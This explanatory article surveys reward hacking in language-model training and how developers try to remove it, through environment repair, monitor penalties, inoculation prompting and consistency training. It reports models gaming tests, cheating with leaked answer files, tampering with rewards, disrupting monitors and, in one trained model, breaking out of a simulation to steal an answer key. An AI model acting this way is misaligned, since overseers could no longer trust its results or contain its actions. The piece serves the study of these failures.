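Deleting a reward need not undo its effects, as the formula for the optimal policy shows. Suppose a creature word appears in 0.1% of the reference policy's answers, and the reward gives those answers an extra 0.05 points, with $\beta = 0.02$. Their odds rise by a factor of $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, which brings the word to 1.2% of answers. If the next model is trained on these answers, its reference policy starts at 1.2%. Deleting the faulty reward then leaves the optimal policy at 1.2%, and the KL penalty helps keep it there, because it penalises any move away from the reference policy, including using the word less. If the reward stayed in place, the figure would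 rise to about 13%. Real training data comes from many sources, so less of the increase would carry over.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered its training data for them. The filter needed to cover more than two words because the investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

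OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found out why its models overused the words "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of them. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. This instruction can suppress the words, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

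GPT-5.5 is good evidence that a habit can outlast the setting that produced it. It does not test the fix, because its training began before the fix was made, and OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely afterwards. The evidence for the cause is also partly circumstantial, since OpenAI describes no training run that left out only the Nerdy reward. The same habit spread to new settings, so this is not a case of one form of gaming replacing another.

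### Automatic tests as rewards

An automatic test doesn't score style, so mentioning goblins or sounding confident earns no reward. But a program can pass a test without solving the problem. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the only test checks that the list 3, 9, 4 gives 9. A program that always returns 9 would earn the full reward.

More tests, hidden from the model, would catch that program, but they would not help if the program could interfere with the testing itself. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom built coding tasks in which a program could exit with a success signal before the tests ran, make every comparison come out as equal, or alter the test report. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four environments with deliberate flaws, which models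 often learned to exploit without being told to.

A model that can take a test repeatedly can raise its score by luck, even if nobody can tamper with the test. Anthropic had Claude agents work as researchers on ten safety problems and flagged 39 of 1,601 sessions for gaming the score, according to Infobae's *Anthropic descubrió que su IA Claude hizo trampa a los humanos* (2026). Some agents resubmitted the same method unchanged so that chance variation might raise the score. If a method's scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten submissions will on average be about 3 points above the method's true score. Other agents generated material that closely resembled the test questions. Anthropic excluded the 39 sessions from its results, which corrects the findings but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

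Recent models still often take shortcuts. CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, leaves a file containing the answer where the model can find it. 24 Kanal's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Rates varied widely by type of task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of game tasks but in every task that involved complex reports or knowledge questions. The instructions did not forbid using the file, so some models may have treated it as a legitimate resource. These rates are therefore poor estimates of how often models cheat when they aren't given access to an answer.

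### How far learned gaming spreads

Repairing a flawed test is enough if the model has learned only to exploit that flaw, but it may have learned something broader. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to game coding tests in the company's training environments also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Outsiders can't train Anthropic's Claude models, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters.

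In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the three exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway at most settings of the KL penalty. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as correct formatting, and obeying the instruction earned nothing.

In another version, the researchers left the exploits out of the prompts and instead fine-tuned the models beforehand on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits. The two Olmo models then learned to game the tests, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models gave misaligned responses in four evaluations after training.

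| Model and run | Open-ended questions from earlier misalignment research | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| 7 billion, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| 32 billion, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| 32 billion, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misbehaviour appeared in one evaluation, where two runs of the same model differed by 26 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly more misaligned than a version trained on the same tasks with the exploits disabled. The comparison was less certain for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its version without exploits had also become slightly misaligned. The invented documents made two of the four models more misaligned before they had gamed anything, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Golechha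 and colleagues conclude that gaming appeared consistently in their experiments but wider misalignment did not.

They suspect that three exploits may be too few, because a model can memorise three tricks, whereas a large variety might push it to learn a general strategy of seeking reward. A later experiment at Anthropic fits this, although it also used a much more capable model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which they knew could be gamed. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

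The checkpoint from which this training started never made an unauthorised attack. However, comparing it with the trained model mixes the effect of flawed environments with the effect of more reinforcement learning in general. Anthropic's public models help to separate these effects, because they have also had extensive reinforcement learning and none misbehaved to the same degree in the same simulations.

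The model trained on flawed environments seemed aligned where there was no clear grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to comply by telling it its answer would be graded and showing it the grader. The gaming had spread from some graded tasks to others without changing how the model behaved elsewhere. A developer who repaired all 80 environments after this training, then checked the model only in ordinary conversation, could easily believe the repair had worked.

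### Repairing the training environments

Developers can avoid leftover habits by discarding the training that produced them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company did this in February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

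The honesty reward had introduced a spurious feature of its own. Honest answers often contain caveats, but a policy can add caveats without getting better at judging what it knows. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had the opposite fault, penalising answers that admitted uncertainty. A developer who tried to correct this by rewarding caveats could produce the behaviour that Anthropic had to remove.

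Going back to an earlier checkpoint works only if someone notices the gaming early. Anthropic did not notice that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to gaming until late in its training. Going back also fails to remove the habit if the model's answers have already entered another dataset, as happened with the goblins.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included gaming, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, in some cases after human reviewers dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms.

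Anthropic believes this work is a major reason its released models behave better than the one it trained on flawed environments. That seems plausible, but the effect of this work is hard to separate from that of alignment training, which the company found could also substantially reduce gaming. Anthropic suspects that flaws it missed contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It has not finished investigating those incidents and does not think gaming in training was the only cause.

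### Penalising or discarding gamed answers

Developers who cannot find every flaw in advance can run a monitor during training. When the monitor flags an answer as gamed, they can lower its reward or leave it out of training (screening). Wong, Engels and Nanda built two environments to compare such remedies on Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that its code must pass. The other is a medical conversation in which part of the reward is for sycophancy.

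*Steering RL training* reports that penalties reduced gaming more than screening did, with monitors of varying accuracy. A small example suggests why. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a coding task: an honest solution, two gamed ones that also pass the tests, and a failed attempt. Passing earns 1 point, and the penalty reduces a flagged answer's reward to 0. Before rescaling, the answers' advantages over the group's average are:

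| Answer | No monitor | Gamed answers left out | Gamed answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Each gamed solution | +0.25 | none | −0.25 |
| Failed attempt | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Screening stops training from reinforcing the gamed answers that the monitor catches, while the penalty also makes the model less likely to produce them. But if the monitor wrongly flags an honest solution and another answer in the group still earns the reward, the penalty makes the model less likely to produce the honest solution, whereas screening only leaves it out of training. This would explain why inaccurate monitors damaged coding performance more when *Steering RL training* combined them with penalties.

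Penalising the gaming that developers detect can also leave less visible gaming in place. Anthropic says it designed its newest training monitor to avoid encouraging evasion.

### Changing the instruction instead of the reward

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) take training examples that contain an unwanted behaviour and add an explicit request for that behaviour to every prompt. If the examples are solutions that pass only the visible test, they add an instruction to write such code. They then use the trained model with ordinary prompts, expecting it to have learned to game tests only when asked.

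This may work because fine-tuning changes a model less when the model was already likely to give the answer. If a model can give only a gamed answer or an honest one, training on the gamed answer pushes the model towards it with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model would have given it anyway. If the model would game the test 1% of the time under the plain prompt and 60% of the time when the prompt asks it to, the strength falls from 0.99 to 0.40.

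Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of training data. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and correlated this with how well the instruction prevented the behaviour afterwards.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems (Mixtral model) | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
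| Greatest-common-divisor problems | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Scoring a review higher because it mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Toxic language | 0.69 |

With a suitable instruction, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings and mostly preserved what the model was meant to learn. In the coding setting, the researchers trained Qwen-2-7B only on gamed solutions. With two of the four inoculating instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because the gamed examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use the language C#, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from a difference between training and test prompts.

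None of the instructions had made that Qwen model game tests before training, yet they still protected it. The simple explanation about expected answers is therefore incomplete.

The method is also sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise without reducing agreement with wrong answers. Developers therefore need to identify the behaviour they want to prevent and describe it precisely, so inoculation offers little protection against faults that nobody has noticed. When the training data contained no unwanted behaviour, adding the instruction did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, but it made the model trained on Reddit replies worse at following instructions.

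A more basic objection is that the model still learns the behaviour. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, tested models fine-tuned on insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning on such code can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. The inoculated models behaved well by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. Prompts about writing code, including one that told the model to write secure code, had the same effect to some degree, so users might well trigger the misbehaviour by accident.

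Wichers and colleagues trained on fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. Adding a request to game the tests to the prompt would make the model game them more often, and the reward would reinforce this. They therefore sketch a variant in which the model answers the plain prompt $x$, and training raises the probability of its answer $y$ under a modified prompt $x'$ that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) use the name recontextualisation for changing the prompt between generating an answer and training on it. Training also raises the probability of honest answers under $x'$, so the method relies on useful skills carrying over to plain prompts better than gaming does.

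The evidence for inoculation is weaker in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model under six prompts, some of which permitted or requested gaming (inoculation prompts). The model learned to game the tests under all six, and soonest when asked to. In two of the evaluations, misbehaviour was most frequent with inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers ran each prompt only once, and they regard their results as less clear than those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. *Steering RL training* found that inoculation gave modest protection, with some loss of performance and large differences between runs.

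### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training is another way to change a model that has already learned to game its reward. It trains the model to give similar answers to related prompts, mostly without human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on 108 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had been fine-tuned to have a particular fault, such as gaming tests or agreeing with users' mistakes.

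In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the developer records the model's answer to a question, such as what the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is. The developer then adds a user's claim that the answer is 14 and trains the model to respond as it did without the claim. Activation consistency training (ACT) uses the same pairs of prompts but trains the model to match its internal activations instead of its words. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared, over 20 runs per method and fault.

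| Planted fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced reward hacking in every run and increased sycophancy in nine of ten runs. The increase in sycophancy under BCT was less consistent and could be due to chance, as could both results for misleading cues.

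Consistency training reduced reward hacking in a model where it had been planted, and increased sycophancy in a separate model that was already sycophantic. Because these were different models, the results don't show that gaming moved from one behaviour to the other. Africa and Mani point out that sycophancy was often present even in answers to plain prompts, so the training copied the fault it was supposed to remove. Earlier studies had applied the same methods to models whose answers to plain prompts were usually sound, so the training reinforced good behaviour.

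Africa and Mani also suggest that this kind of training removes a uniform fault less effectively than a varied one. Sycophantic answers nearly all validate and praise the user in the same way, whereas models game tests in many ways. In their comparison of a small and a large Llama model, the two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

Some consistency methods generate several answers, score them, and train the model on the highest-scoring one. This increases a fault if answers with higher scores are more likely to have it. For example, suppose 60% of the answers in the higher-scoring half are sycophantic, compared with 40% in the lower half. The best of three answers comes from the higher half seven times out of eight, so 57.5% of the chosen answers are sycophantic, instead of the 50% expected without selection. But in most of the cases that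 Africa and Mani examined, the score was almost unrelated to the fault, and training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking at least as well as choosing among several.

In a control experiment, fine-tuning models on their own most likely answers also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points, and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Much of the benefit may therefore come from fine-tuning on the model's own answers, whether or not the training encourages consistency. In another comparison, using a Skywork reward model to choose the training answers reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, so the pattern is not limited to consistency methods.

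Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama base models, which had not had ordinary post-training, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions tuned to follow instructions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend dealing with sycophancy before applying consistency methods.

They also recommend testing models again afterwards, even when the original fault has declined. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Complying with harmful requests earned these models no reward, so the rise is a side effect rather than a new form of gaming. The reduction in reward hacking may not hold for larger models. In exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, methods that train on the model's own answers increased reward hacking.
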